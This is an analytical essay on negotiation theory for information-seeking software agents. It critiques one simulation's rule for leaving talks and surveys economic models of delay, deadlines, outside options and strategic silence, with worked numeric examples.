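Here γ is the starting point of the curve, κ moves the first offer part of the way from γ to the reserve price, and the exponent 1/β determines whether an agent concedes early or late. (The printed version has γ − R in the last bracket, presumably a misprint, because a buyer's offers would then fall from round to round, which contradicts the model's rule.) An agent accepted a proposal that was better for it than the one it was about to make, and left if its next proposal would be worse for it than its zero-utility price.

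For each experiment, the researchers drew 10,000 pairs of agents and defined welfare as the average of their utilities. They drew the reserve prices from a normal distribution and the three curve settings from uniform distributions, but the paper doesn't give the ranges.

The buyer from the first section shows how the rule for leaving separates the types. It opens at 8 and concedes with an exponent of 2, reaching 20 after ten rounds. If the curve simply continues after that, as the printed formula allows, its planned offers and its limits are:

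| Proposals made (k) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next planned offer | 15.68 | 17.72 | 20.00 | 22.52 | 25.28 | 28.28 |
| Limit if secretive | 15.93 | 15.64 | 15.37 | 15.13 | 14.90 | 14.69 |
| Limit if price-only | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Limit if message-counting | 25.11 | 25.58 | 26.02 | 26.44 | 26.85 | 27.23 |

The secretive buyer leaves instead of offering 17.72, and the price-only buyer leaves instead of offering 22.52. The message-counting buyer offers 22.52 and then 25.28, and leaves instead of offering 28.28. If the seller holds out at 17, the price-only buyer and the message-counting buyer accept at the same time and pay the same price. If the seller holds out at 22, only the message-counting buyer accepts. If that seller's reserve price is 21, the good goes to a buyer who values it at 20, less than the seller does.

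The results for the standard protocol, without the researchers' proposed changes, follow the same pattern. Buron and colleagues report that curious agents led to longer talks and higher prices, and secretive agents to shorter talks and lower prices. They state this in their conclusion without giving average lengths or prices. The closest they come to measuring length is a remark about the message limits they tried. A limit stopped affecting welfare at about 500 messages for secretive agents, 750 for price-only agents and 1,000 for curious ones, because most negotiations had ended by then.

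The paper doesn't report results for buyers and sellers separately, so it is also unclear whose prices were higher. Under this rule, a curious buyer pays more, but a curious seller should settle for less.

Secretive agents had negative average welfare. Whenever talks failed, they had revealed information and received nothing for it, and some pairs could not have agreed on any price. Secretive and curious agents both did worse against each other than against price-only opponents. For curious agents, this was because secretive opponents left more often.

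Comparisons between the types need more care, because each type's welfare is calculated with a different formula. If a negotiation fails after 90 proposals, a price-only buyer scores 0 and a message-counting buyer scores 20. The difference comes entirely from the assumed preference for messages.

### Why gathered information should not raise the price a buyer accepts

The rule for leaving conflicts with the utility function that it is supposed to serve. Suppose the buyer has made k proposals and has to choose between accepting the current price and walking away. The difference in utility is

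(R·Δ − price) − R·(Δ − 1) = R − price.

The factor Δ cancels out. The buyer keeps what it has learned whether or not it buys, so this information is like a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover. With R = 20, accepting is better than leaving at any price below 20 and worse at any price above it, however long the talks have lasted.

At k = 10 and a price of 22, the message-counting buyer gets a utility of 4.0 from accepting and 6.0 from leaving, so a buyer that maximised its utility would leave. The simulated buyer compares the price with 26.0 and treats it as acceptable because accepting would give it more than zero. In the example above, it accepts 22 one proposal later, for a utility of 4.4, when leaving would have given it 6.4. A rational buyer would never accept more than 20, and it has no need to offer more than 20 either, because it can make its concessions as small as it likes.

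The formula doesn't support the advice to reject at the end, either. Suppose the slow buyer has made its 90 proposals and the seller asks for 12. The buyer gets a utility of 28 if it accepts and 20 if it rejects. It should reject only if the price is still above 20.

A real fallback changes how an agent should bargain. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) gives the example of Bo, who has time to propose only one restaurant to a friend. Fast food is worth 0.3 to Bo, and the friend would accept it with a probability of 0.9. Sushi is worth 0.9, but the probability of acceptance is 0.2. If Bo gets nothing when the friend refuses, fast food is the better proposal, with an expected utility of 0.27 against 0.18 for sushi. If Bo has a meal worth 0.2 in the freezer, sushi is better, at 0.34 against 0.29. Bo can also ignore any option worth less than the frozen meal.

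Bo eats the frozen meal only if the talks fail. If Bo instead received something worth 0.2 whatever the friend answered, proposing fast food would be worth 0.47 and proposing sushi 0.38, so Bo should propose fast food, just as if there were no fallback. Information in the model of Buron and colleagues is likewise a benefit that the agent receives whatever the other side answers.

The highest price a buyer should accept therefore depends on when it gets to keep the information. After ten proposals, with information worth 6.0, the possibilities are:

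| When the buyer keeps the information | Utility of a deal | Utility of leaving | Highest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 26 − price | 6 | 20 |
| Only if the talks fail | 20 − price | 6 | 14 |
| Only if there is a deal | 26 − price | 0 | 26 |

The paper makes arguments that belong to different rows. Its claim that curious agents can hold out for a very good price would be right if a deal made them forfeit the information, as in the second row. Its claim that they may accept an overpriced deal to collect information would make sense in the third row, for instance if the seller opened its accounts only to paying customers. The paper's formula belongs to the first row, where neither claim holds.

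Information that the buyer has yet to receive can affect its decision, because accepting a price ends the messages. Suppose the seller asks for 14 after the buyer's tenth proposal and will not go lower. The buyer would gain 6 by accepting. If it makes one more proposal first, it gains another 0.42 from the message but risks losing the deal. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the seller leaves is below 7%. After 90 proposals, the chance would have to be below 1.4%. So valuing information can lead a rational buyer to accept later, though not at a worse price.

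### The same mistake in reverse

The secretive agent's rule for leaving has the opposite fault. After ten proposals, its zero-utility price is 15.37. If the seller asks for 17 and will not move, the simulated buyer eventually leaves with a utility of −4.63, when accepting would have given it −1.63. The difference is again R − price, here 3. The buyer cannot take back what it has revealed, so if it is rational, it also prefers any price below 20 to leaving.

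The secretive buyer loses 0.79 from the first proposal and 0.25 from the eleventh, so it should consider secrecy before it starts talking, and its reluctance should be greatest at the start and then decline. It has reason to stay out of talks that will probably fail, or to open with an offer that the seller is likely to accept. The simulated agent starts talking without weighing these losses, and becomes more likely to leave as the loss from each further message shrinks.

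*DisCSPs with Privacy Recast as Planning Problems for Utility-based Agents* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2016) gives a better rule for agents that lose utility by revealing things. The agents schedule a meeting by exchanging messages. Before each message, an agent estimates what it will have to reveal if it continues, and it quits if the best utility it can expect is lower than the utility it has now. In tests on randomly generated meetings, agents that could quit lost 39% less privacy and sent 71% fewer messages than agents that always continued. They still solved 98% of the problems that the others solved, because they mostly quit when no time suited everyone.

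The rule is still easy to misapply. In one of the paper's examples, an agreement is worth 5 to a student, and revealing whether she is free at 8, 10 or 2 o'clock costs her 1, 2 or 4 respectively. She has already revealed her answer for 8 o'clock. If she now proposes 2 o'clock, her total cost will be 5 or 7 with equal chance, so her expected utility is 5 − 6 = −1. Savaux and colleagues have her quit because this is negative. But her 8 o'clock answer has already cost her 1, so quitting also leaves her with −1, and under their own rule she has no reason to prefer it.

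### Which results depend on the rule for leaving

The simulated agents of all three types used the same family of concession curves, so an agent's type could affect its behaviour only through its zero-utility price. Every difference between the types' behaviour therefore depends on the faulty comparison.

The least secure result is that curious buyers pay higher prices. If a curious buyer's offer curve rises toward its initial reserve price, as in the example above, it pays more than a price-only buyer only in deals above that price, which a rational buyer would refuse. A rational message-counting buyer might even pay less than a price-only one, because a seller moving down a fixed curve makes lower offers to a buyer that waits for more messages.

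The claim that talks will run longer is easier to defend, because a rational buyer who gains from the next message has a reason to delay. The simulation doesn't measure that delay, however. Its curious agents talked longer because they were willing to continue past the point where a price-only agent would have left, not because they conceded more slowly.

The rule only partly explains why secretive agents have negative average welfare. Under the formula, any secretive agent that makes a proposal and fails to get a deal has negative utility, and when the two sides' reserve prices are incompatible, it can avoid this only by staying out. But the rule also makes talks fail in cases where the agent could still have bought below its initial reserve price. If secretive agents accepted those deals, their average would rise, though the published figures don't show whether it would become positive.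 Their curious opponents would also benefit, since they did worse against secretive agents because those agents left early. Some of that gap would probably remain, because a rational secretive agent still has a reason to keep its talks short.

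## When a taste for talk delays the deal, and when it only changes the price

A buyer who enjoys the talks has good reason to wait if the seller lowers the price on a fixed schedule. A seller who knows the buyer enjoys them can respond, for example by offering a price the buyer would rather accept than keep talking. Whether the talks still run long depends on how much the buyer gains from each round, what the seller knows, and whether either side can leave.

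### Talk as an inside option

Suppose an information-seeking buyer gains g from each round that ends without a deal. Talk is then an inside option, like the seller's use of her house, which Muthoo (1999) analyses in *Inside Options*.

Suppose for now that the seller cares only about the price, and that both sides know g. Call V the buyer's gain when it makes the offer, and W its gain when the seller does. If the buyer rejects the seller's offer, it receives g now and V a round later, so the seller has to leave it

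W = g + δV.

If the seller rejects the buyer's offer, it gets S − W a round later. The buyer therefore has to leave it δ(S − W), and keeps

V = S − δ(S − W).

Putting the first equation into the second gives

V = S/(1 + δ) + δg/(1 − δ²).

The first term is Rubinstein's result for agents that care only about price, and the second is the amount added by the taste for talk. With S = 10, δ = 0.9 and g = 0.50, the buyer's gain rises from 5.26 to 7.63 as the price falls from 14.74 to 12.37. The seller still accepts in the first round.

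The talks stay short because a round of talk gives the buyer 0.50 but shrinks the surplus by 1, a tenth of its value. Each extra round would leave the two sides 0.50 worse off in total, so there is always a price that both would rather agree on now than keep talking. Endless talk would be worth g/(1 − δ) = 5 to the buyer. Through the price, the buyer gets the equivalent of that 5, plus 2.63, the usual first proposer's share of the remaining 5.

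An observer would have trouble distinguishing the buyer's taste for talk from patience, because a buyer who cared only about price and had a discount factor of 0.966 would also pay 12.37 in the first round. Charging the buyer a fee of 0.50 per round would return the price to 14.74 without shortening the talks.

The timing of the information also matters. Busch and Wen proved that, for any fixed sequence of payoffs during disagreement, a party's terms depend only on what it receives after rejecting the other side's offers. A buyer that learns something only when the seller rejects the buyer's own offer cannot obtain that information by refusing the seller's price. Its taste for talk therefore gives it no bargaining power, and it pays 14.74, the same as a buyer with no taste for talk.

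If the seller gains from talking too, the two motives largely cancel. The buyer's gain as proposer becomes

V = S/(1 + δ) + (δ·g_buyer − g_seller)/(1 − δ²).

When each side gains 0.40 a round, the price is 14.95, close to the 14.74 that two price-only agents would agree on. A secretive seller does badly because it loses value by talking. If it loses 0.20 in each round without a deal while the buyer gains 0.50, the price falls to 11.32.

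### When talking is worth more than trading

These results hold only while g is at most (1 − δ)S, which is 1 in the example. At that limit, the buyer already gets the whole surplus. At g = 1.20, endless talk is worth 12 to the buyer, more than it would gain by paying the seller's reserve price of 10, so the buyer would not stop talking at any price the seller could accept. Muthoo excludes this case by assuming that keeping the house forever is worth less to its owner than the house is worth to the buyer, since otherwise there would be no gains from trade.

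When both sides like talking, the sum of their gains has to stay below the threshold. A buyer who gains 0.60 a round would settle at once with a price-only seller, at 11.89. But if the seller also gains 0.60, endless talk is worth 6 to each of them, and a surplus of 10 is too small to give both sides 6. Two agents that would each settle quickly with a price-only opponent may therefore never settle with each other.

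The threshold is also much lower for software, because a program may need only a fraction of a second for a round and so loses very little by waiting for another. With δ = 0.999, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.01. Even below this threshold, a small taste for talk has a large effect on the price. A gain of half a cent per round lowers it from 15.00 to 12.50.

The logarithmic formula of Buron and colleagues has no discounting, so the threshold is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold would be 1, which is more than the 0.83 their buyer gains from its first message when the base is 10. That buyer would then settle in the first round with a price-only seller who anticipated its behaviour.

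### The other side can leave

Talks can go on forever only if the seller is willing to stay. The seller gains nothing from talking, so it prefers any alternative. Suppose the buyer gains 1.20 from each round and the seller has a standing offer of 10.01 from a third party. The seller would rather take that offer than listen to more questions. The buyer can't keep the seller talking by promising a better price later, because the buyer would have no reason to keep the promise. The buyer therefore opens with 10.01, and the seller accepts.

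A good outside offer to the seller also limits how much a buyer can gain from a milder taste for talk. In the first section, a standing offer of 14 had no effect on the price, because the seller was already getting 14.74. Against a buyer with g = 0.50, the seller would get only 12.37 without the offer, so its threat to leave becomes credible and the price rises to 14. Any g between 0.16 and 1 leads to the same price when the buyer opens. Muthoo's non-technical introduction gives the example of a marriage. A wife who suffers less than her husband from their quarrels gets the better deal at home, but she loses this advantage if he would do well enough out of a divorce.

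Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1993), in *A Strategic Negotiations Model with Applications to an International Crisis*, studied bargaining in which delay helps one side and hurts the other. Their case is an imagined hijacking of an airliner bound for Israel. The two sides bargain over how many of 800 prisoners Israel will release, and as time passes the hijackers gain from publicity while Israel loses. Their other examples include a company that keeps advertising a harmful product while it fights a ban in court, and a software agent that uses a shared resource while it negotiates over who may have it.

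The two sides alternate offers without a time limit, and either can leave for good when it receives one. For Israel, leaving means launching a military operation. For the hijackers, it means blowing up the plane. The main assumptions are:

- Each side knows the other's preferences.
- Each side prefers more of what they are dividing, and cares about the outcome and its date but not about the offers made along the way.
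- Each period of delay brings one side a fixed gain and costs the other a fixed amount.
- The losing side would rather leave early than late, while the gaining side would rather leave late.
- In the first period, there is some agreement that the losing side prefers to leaving. Whenever there is such an agreement, the gaining side also prefers it to leaving a period later.
- Bargaining forever without a deal is the worst outcome for both.

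Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the two sides agree in the first period if the side that gains from delay opens. If the side that loses from delay opens, they agree in the first period when it loses more than the other side gains, and in the second period otherwise.

The running example shows why. Suppose the seller has its standing offer of 14, and each round of delay costs it 1 whether it then sells to the buyer or leaves. If the buyer opens, it offers 14, just enough to keep the seller from leaving, and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, the buyer can refuse and offer 14 in the next round, gaining 6 plus the value it places on a round of talk. When that value is 0.50, the seller can match the buyer's gain from waiting by asking 13.50 at once. The seller then gains 3.50, more than the 3 it would gain by waiting. When the value is 1.20, the seller would have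 to ask 12.80 and would gain only 2.80. It therefore prefers to make an offer that the buyer will refuse, and they trade at 14 in the second round.

The terms depend mostly on the losing side's threat to leave. The gaining side's threat has no effect, since that side benefits from waiting. The losing side does worse if it makes the first offer, because it can leave only in reply to an offer and so gives up its first chance to leave. Kraus and Wilkenfeld also consider a case in which the hijackers gain from delay until some date and lose from it afterward. The deal still comes at once if Israel loses more from delay than the hijackers gain, provided that the hijackers' later losses are smaller than Israel's.

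The model assumes that bargaining forever is the worst outcome for a side that gains a fixed amount from every period, although such a side should like endless talks. This assumption is the weakest part of the model if we apply it to information-seeking agents. It is reasonable for hijackers, who can't stay on a runway forever, but much less so for a program that collects data.

Kraus and Wilkenfeld doubted that real negotiators, or even simulated ones, would settle so quickly. They expected delays once the two sides lacked full information and a third party could intervene. But their later paper with Zlotkin, *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints* (1995), applies the approach to agents that share resources or tasks, includes cases of incomplete information, and reports efficient agreements without delays. So missing information doesn't always prolong talks, and the effect depends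 on what information is missing.

### Waiting while the information is good

So far, the buyer has gained the same amount from every round. In practice, the first few answers usually teach it more than later ones do. Suppose the buyer's gain in round t is 3·0.7^t, counting from t = 0, and that a round of delay still costs a tenth of the surplus. Another round then benefits the two sides together as long as the buyer gains more than 1 from it:

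| Rounds of talk before the deal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain from one more round | 3.00 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Total gain of both sides, valued at the outset | 10.00 | 12.00 | 12.99 | 13.37 | 13.39 | 13.21 |

The best time for a deal is t = 4, after four rounds of talk, and this is also when two rational agents agree. If the buyer makes the first offer, they trade at 13.98. The delay is efficient because no earlier deal could make both sides better off. But the seller's gain is worth only 2.61 at the outset, compared with 4.74 against a price-only buyer.

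If the seller had a standing offer of 14 elsewhere, it would leave in the first round unless the buyer matched that offer. So the buyer would pay 14 immediately and gain 6 instead of 10.78. The threat to leave shortens the talks here, but it reduces the total gain by 3.39.

Economists have studied efficient delay mainly in cases where the surplus changes over time. In *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, Merlo and Wilson (1995) let the surplus vary randomly from period to period and worked out when players would postpone a deal. *Efficient delays in a stochastic model of bargaining* (Merlo and Wilson, 1997) identifies a class of such games with a single stationary equilibrium payoff, which is efficient even when agreement comes late.

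Some laboratory evidence suggests that people can wait when waiting might increase the surplus. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) tested this in groups. In theory, groups never settle too early if every member has to agree, as a buyer and a seller do, but they may if a majority can decide. The experiment supported both predictions, but the incentive to wait was a sum of money that might grow, not a taste for information.

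A changing outside option can have a similar effect. In *Outside Option and Optimal Bargaining Dynamics* (2022), one player makes demands and the other has an outside option whose value rises and falls. The first player lowers its demand only when the option reaches a new high, and the second leaves if the option becomes good enough. Efficiency requires both the delays and the breakdowns, even though neither player hides anything.

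Delay can be inefficient even with full information. Furusawa and Wen (2003), in *Bargaining with stochastic disagreement payoffs*, found that deals can come too late when the payoffs during disagreement vary at random and a player can postpone its offer without losing its turn. Both conditions seem plausible for conversations, where the next answer may be valuable or worthless and a negotiator can often ask another question before naming a price.

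### When the seller cannot see the motive

The seller knows the buyer's motive in these examples. Now suppose the seller makes the first offer without knowing whether the buyer cares only about price or also gains 0.50 from each round.

The seller would offer 15.26 to a buyer it knew to be price-only, which leaves the buyer 4.74. If only information-seeking buyers refused this price, the seller would know that any buyer who refused was information-seeking. That buyer could then offer 12.37 in the next round and gain 7.63, which is worth 6.87 today. A price-only buyer would prefer this to 4.74, so it would refuse as well. But if both kinds of buyer refuse, the seller learns nothing about the buyer's motive from a refusal.

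The seller can avoid this problem with a lower first price. At 12.63, both kinds of buyer accept, and the seller gains 2.63. At 13.13, a price-only buyer would gain 6.87 and is just willing to accept, but an information-seeking buyer refuses because waiting is worth 7.37 to it. A refusal now shows that the buyer seeks information, and the two trade at 12.37 in the second round. Valued at the start of talks, that later deal is worth 2.13 to the seller. The seller does better by asking 13.13 than 12.63 if it thinks the chance of facing an information-seeking buyer is below one half.

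In this equilibrium, the information-seeking buyer gets its deal a round late. The price-only buyer gets its deal at once, and it pays 13.13 instead of 15.26 only because other buyers like to talk. Other equilibria may exist, depending on what the seller infers from an unexpected move.

Negotiators can also use delay to signal their reserve prices. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) considers a buyer and a seller who are each unsure of the other's reserve price and can wait as long as they like before making an offer. It opens with a newspaper report of an American and a North Korean general who faced each other in silence for four and a half hours at Panmunjom in 1969.

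In Cramton's equilibrium, both traders begin by saying nothing. The longer the silence lasts, the less each expects to gain, since a trader with much to gain would have spoken sooner. Eventually one makes an offer, and the length of its silence reveals its reserve price. The other either accepts at once or stays silent for a while to show that it needs better terms, then makes a counter-offer that the first accepts. Price-only agents need at most two offers to reach a deal, but they may lose much of their joint surplus.

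Silence works as a signal for the same reason as a firm's endurance in a strike. Suppose the seller has revealed a reserve price of 10 and asks 13.16, which a buyer at 16 is just willing to pay. A buyer at 12 can't accept, and has to wait longer than a buyer at 16 would be willing to. Under Cramton's formula, the extra wait in rounds is

δ · ln[(16 − 10)/(12 − 10)] / (−ln δ),

or about 9.4 when δ = 0.9. The buyer then offers 10.95 and the seller accepts. By that time, the wait alone has reduced the value of the deal to 37% of what it would have been. Cramton notes that this is one of a continuum of possible equilibria.

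An agent that gains from waiting would make delay a weaker signal of a low reserve price, because the seller couldn't tell a low reserve price from a low cost of delay. But the waiting in Cramton's model is silent, and a message-counting agent gains nothing from silence. A seller might therefore learn something from how a buyer delays. A buyer who stays silent for nine rounds is probably patient or short of money, while one who spends them asking questions may want the answers.

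Wickelgren shows in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* that a seller in this setting can end up worse off for being able to break off talks and sell on the open market. A buyer with a low valuation may then be less able to prove it by waiting, in which case buyers with high valuations can't all accept the seller's offer at once.

### When the parties choose what each round is worth

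A buyer's gain from a round may depend on whether the seller chooses to answer. Models of strikes have this feature because a union decides in each period whether to work or strike. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer (1989) found equilibria in which several periods of strikes come before a wage agreement, even though both sides are rational and fully informed.

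Busch and Wen give an example that also fits an exchange of information. Two players bargain over how to divide a surplus of 1 in every future period. In each period until they agree, each player chooses between two actions, one of which we can read as answering the other player's questions. Answering lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other's by 0.6, so neither would answer if there were only one period, even though each gets 0.4 if both answer and zero if neither does.

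Over many periods, each player can reward answers with a better offer and punish silence with a worse one. If the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than 0.3 per period can be an equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, they answer each other's questions forever but never agree, because the proposer always demands the whole surplus and the other always refuses. This gives them 0.4 each, although an immediate deal could have given them 0.5. Neither makes a reasonable offer, because that would move both players into an equilibrium that gives the one who made it only about 0.3.

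The pattern requires an answer to benefit the player who receives it more than withholding it benefits the other player. In a second example, the gain from withholding is always at least as large as the benefit of an answer, so no equilibrium includes answers and the players agree at once. Having the choice to answer or withhold is therefore not enough to cause delay. In the first example, an immediate deal is also possible, and the theory does not predict which equilibrium will occur.

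Differences in patience can also delay a deal. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model with Different Time Preferences* (Houba and Wen, 2006) shows that both sides can benefit from a few periods of disagreement first. The less patient side receives good payoffs early, and the more patient side gets better terms in the agreement that follows. The players use disagreement to make this trade because an agreement with the same shares in every period can't reproduce it.

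### Long talks between price-only traders

Even traders with no taste for talk can benefit from many rounds of it if they can prove what they say. In *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (Mao, Paes Leme and Wang, 2021), a buyer and a seller exchange verifiable evidence before the seller names a final price. The buyer might show a competitor's quote, and the seller might show what its materials cost. Each commits in advance to a rule for what it will disclose, and talking does not lower either side's payoff.

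In one of their examples, the seller's cost is 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the buyer's value is 6 with probability one third and 3 otherwise. Without talks, a seller with a cost of 2 asks for 6, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 4 is better than a certain gain of 1. That seller then fails to sell to a buyer whose value is 3, although both could have gained from trading. The total expected gain is 2.67, compared with 3 if they traded whenever both could gain.

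The buyer can improve on this by disclosing some of what it knows. Suppose first that the seller's cost is certain to be 2. A buyer whose value is 6 admits it one third of the time and otherwise sends the same message as a buyer whose value is 3. That shared message lowers the chance that the buyer's value is 6 from one third to one quarter. Asking for 6 and asking for 3 now both earn the seller 1 on average, so it is willing to ask for 3, and every sale goes through. Full honesty would also produce a sale every time, but the buyer would always pay its full value and gain nothing.

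When the seller's cost is uncertain too, one message from the buyer raises the total only to 2.92. The total reaches 3 only if the seller goes first. When its cost is 0, the seller reveals this half the time, and the buyer then has no need to say anything. If the seller reveals nothing, the buyer raises its estimate of the chance that the cost is 2 from one half to two thirds, and then finds it worthwhile to disclose enough for every sale to go through.

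When the buyer's value can be 3, 6 or 12, the traders need at least three rounds of disclosure to realise all the gains from trade. Mao and colleagues prove that if a finite number of rounds achieves everything that talking can achieve, the result is fully efficient. They conjecture that a finite number is always enough when each side has finitely many possible values. If no finite number were enough, the traders could keep gaining from further talk indefinitely.

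The benefit of these extra rounds is small, so they are worthwhile only if talking causes little delay. In the example with two buyer values, suppose each message delays the sale by a round. With δ = 0.9, one message brings the total gain to 0.9 × 2.92 = 2.63, which is less than the 2.67 available without any talk. One message increases the total gain only if δ is above 0.914, and a second increases it further only if δ is above 0.972. Two programs that exchange messages in milliseconds would easily meet both conditions, and could hold a long conversation even if they cared only about the price.

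## How information-seeking differs from risk-neutral and deadline-driven bargaining

Agents that prolong a negotiation for different reasons make different decisions when they face the same offer, but those reasons can't be inferred from the negotiation's length.

### Three stopping rules for one offer

Suppose the seller asks for 14. Accepting would gain the buyer 6. The buyer expects the price to fall by 0.50 each round until it reaches 10, whatever the buyer does, and so expects to gain 6.50 by buying next round at 13.50.

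Let u_t be the buyer's gain if it accepts in round t, and V_{t+1} what it expects to get from the next round onward if it continues and then acts as well as it can. Let g_t be the value of what it would learn from one more round. The stopping rules are:

| Buyer | Accepts in round t when |
|---|---|
| Price-only | u_t ≥ δ·V_{t+1} |
| Information-seeking | u_t ≥ g_t + δ·V_{t+1} |
| Deadline-driven | u_t ≥ V_{t+1}, where V is zero after the last round |

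With δ = 0.9, the price-only buyer accepts 14, because one more round is worth 0.9 × 6.50 = 5.85 and two more are worth only 5.67. An information-seeking buyer with the same δ and a g of 0.50 continues, because one more round is worth at least 0.50 + 5.85 = 6.35. The deadline-driven buyer loses nothing by waiting, so it continues as long as it expects a lower price. If the talks end after five more rounds, it accepts 11.50 in the last one. It would accept any price up to 20 in that round, since it would have no reason to keep waiting.

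How long the information-seeking buyer continues depends on what it counts as information. If it gains 0.50 from every message, whatever the content, it stops seven rounds later, at a price of 10.50. It would gain 9.50 by accepting then, and one more round would be worth the same amount, 0.50 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.50. If it values content, and each reply is worth half as much as the one before, it accepts a price of 13 after two rounds, because a third round would be worth 0.125 + 0.9 × 7.50 = 6.875, less than the 7 it gains by accepting.

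A deadline can also affect the offers that a buyer makes. The planning method of Baarslag and colleagues, which the third section applied to offers costing 0.20 each, treats a deadline as a special kind of cost. Offers are free up to the limit and infinitely expensive beyond it. Take the price-only buyer from that section, who thinks that the chance of acceptance rises evenly from zero at 10 to certainty at 20. With j offers left, it should ask for a share v_j of the surplus, where

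v_j = ½ + ½·(v_{j−1})², and v_0 = 0.

With four offers left, the buyer's best plan is to try 12.58, 13.05, 13.75 and 15, in that order. With more time, it starts lower, and it uses every offer if the seller keeps refusing.

### Risk aversion and patience

An agent's attitude to risk concerns gambles over the price, so it is separate from the value of talk. The information-seeking buyer above is risk-neutral about money, like the price-only buyer. Risk aversion usually shortens talks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the seller leaves before the next round. A risk-neutral, deadline-driven buyer still waits, because its expected gain from waiting, 0.95 × 6.50 = 6.18, is more than the 6 it would gain by accepting 14. A buyer whose utility is the square root of its gain accepts, because accepting is worth 2.45 to it and waiting is worth 2.42. Risk aversion therefore can't explain why a buyer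 turns down a good price to keep talking. A liking for risk could, but a tester can check for that without any talks by offering the buyer a choice between a certain price and a gamble with the same average.

Patience is much harder to distinguish from a preference for talking. A price-only buyer with δ = 0.95 also refuses 14, since one more round is worth 6.18 to it. It accepts 10.50 after seven rounds, at the same point as the message-counting buyer with δ = 0.9, so a seller who lowered its price on this schedule would see the same behaviour from both. If the seller lowered its price in silence, the patient buyer would still wait, but the message-counting buyer would take 14 immediately.

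### Waiting for the first deadline

In these examples, the seller lowers its price whatever the buyer does. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) studied bargaining in which both sides act strategically and each has a firm deadline that the other doesn't know. The agents can make and accept offers at any moment, and both know the size of the surplus and how likely each possible deadline is. In the only equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the first deadline, when the agent facing it gives the other the whole surplus.

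Suppose the buyer has to finish in ten minutes and the seller in fifteen. After four minutes, the buyer offers to split the surplus by paying 15. An agent with plenty of time would have held out, so the seller concludes that the buyer's deadline is near and waits for a better offer. If the seller accepted, the buyer would regret the offer, because acceptance would suggest that the seller's deadline was even nearer and that the buyer could have outwaited it. The same argument applies to every other split. The buyer therefore makes no concession until the tenth minute, when it offers 20 and gains nothing.

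In most cases, an agent's payoff in this model doesn't depend on its discount factor or its attitude to risk. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, raising the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered the price from 14.74 to 13.10. An agent with a deadline has more reason to hide when it has to leave than to avoid seeming impatient.

Such an extreme result depends on the assumptions. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), nobody knows exactly when the deadline will come, and some agents are obstinate. Rational agents copy the obstinate agents' demands and risk running out of time. If obstinate agents hold to fixed demands and are very rare, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two gains. In the running example, that is a price of 15, however impatient either side is. Both models produce late deals between agents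 with no interest in information, but the first gives one agent the whole surplus, while the second divides it evenly.

### Agents that gain from a late deal

Some agents prefer a late deal for reasons unrelated to the talks. Fatima and colleagues give the example of a seller who would rather provide a service later. In their model, a buyer's utility from a deal is (20 − price)·δ^t. When δ is above 1, a deal at the same price is worth more in a later round. *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, an earlier paper by Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, also considers a version that adds a fixed amount for each unit of time. This fixed amount looks almost the same as the gain g of an information-seeking agent.

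When talks fail, an information-seeking agent keeps what it has learned, whereas an agent in these models benefits from longer talks only if they end in a deal. The second agent therefore wants a late agreement and would be dissatisfied with long talks that fail.

The best strategy depends on which side has to finish first. If the buyer knows that the seller's reserve price is 10 but is unsure of its deadline, the model prescribes the following:

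| Possible seller deadlines | Buyer gains from time | Buyer loses from time |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier than the buyer's | Offer less than 10 for a while, then 10 and no more | Offer 10 almost at once and no more |
| Some earlier, some later | The same, then rise to 20 by the buyer's own deadline if the seller is still there | Offer 10 almost at once, then rise to 20 by the buyer's own deadline if the seller is still there |
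| All later than the buyer's | Hold the opening price, then offer 20 at the deadline | Offer 20 almost at once |

In the last row, the seller can wait longer than the buyer, so the buyer must eventually pay 20, and time affects only when it pays. The side with the later deadline gets the whole surplus, as in Sandholm and Vulkan's model, but here an agent's attitude to time still affects its behaviour and payoff.

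Even a buyer that gains from delay has to limit it, because the seller might leave. In one example, the seller has fifteen possible deadlines, all earlier than the buyer's, and the buyer must choose which one to offer 10 by. If the buyer gains from delay, with δ = 1.6, its expected utility is highest when it waits until the seventh. With δ = 1, it should make the offer by the first, because waiting would risk the deal for no benefit. Fatima and colleagues also change the acceptance rule so that the buyer compares the seller's price with the price it would offer now, instead of its next planned offer, because the seller may be about to quit.

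### The deadline effect in the laboratory

People also settle late. In *Bargaining under a deadline*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003) cite a sample of civil cases in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker had found the same pattern in bargaining experiments in 1988, which became known as the deadline effect. According to Gneezy and colleagues, the effect varied much less with the details of the bargaining than other features of the outcome did.

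Gneezy and colleagues designed a game to test whether people delay to get better terms. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either add at least one token or end the game, in which case both get nothing. Without a deadline, a responder who expects a purely selfish proposer should refuse everything below 24, because the proposer would always rather keep one token than none. With a deadline, the predicted split is reversed, because the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, leaving the responder no time to hold out for more.

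The 96 participants played 25 games each for tokens worth five cents. One group had no deadline, a second had three minutes per game and a third had one minute:

| | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's average share of the 25 tokens | 13.34 | 11.48 | 10.52 |
| Agreements in the first 40 seconds | 42% | 15.3% | 7.1% |
| Games without agreement | 13% | 20% | 22% |

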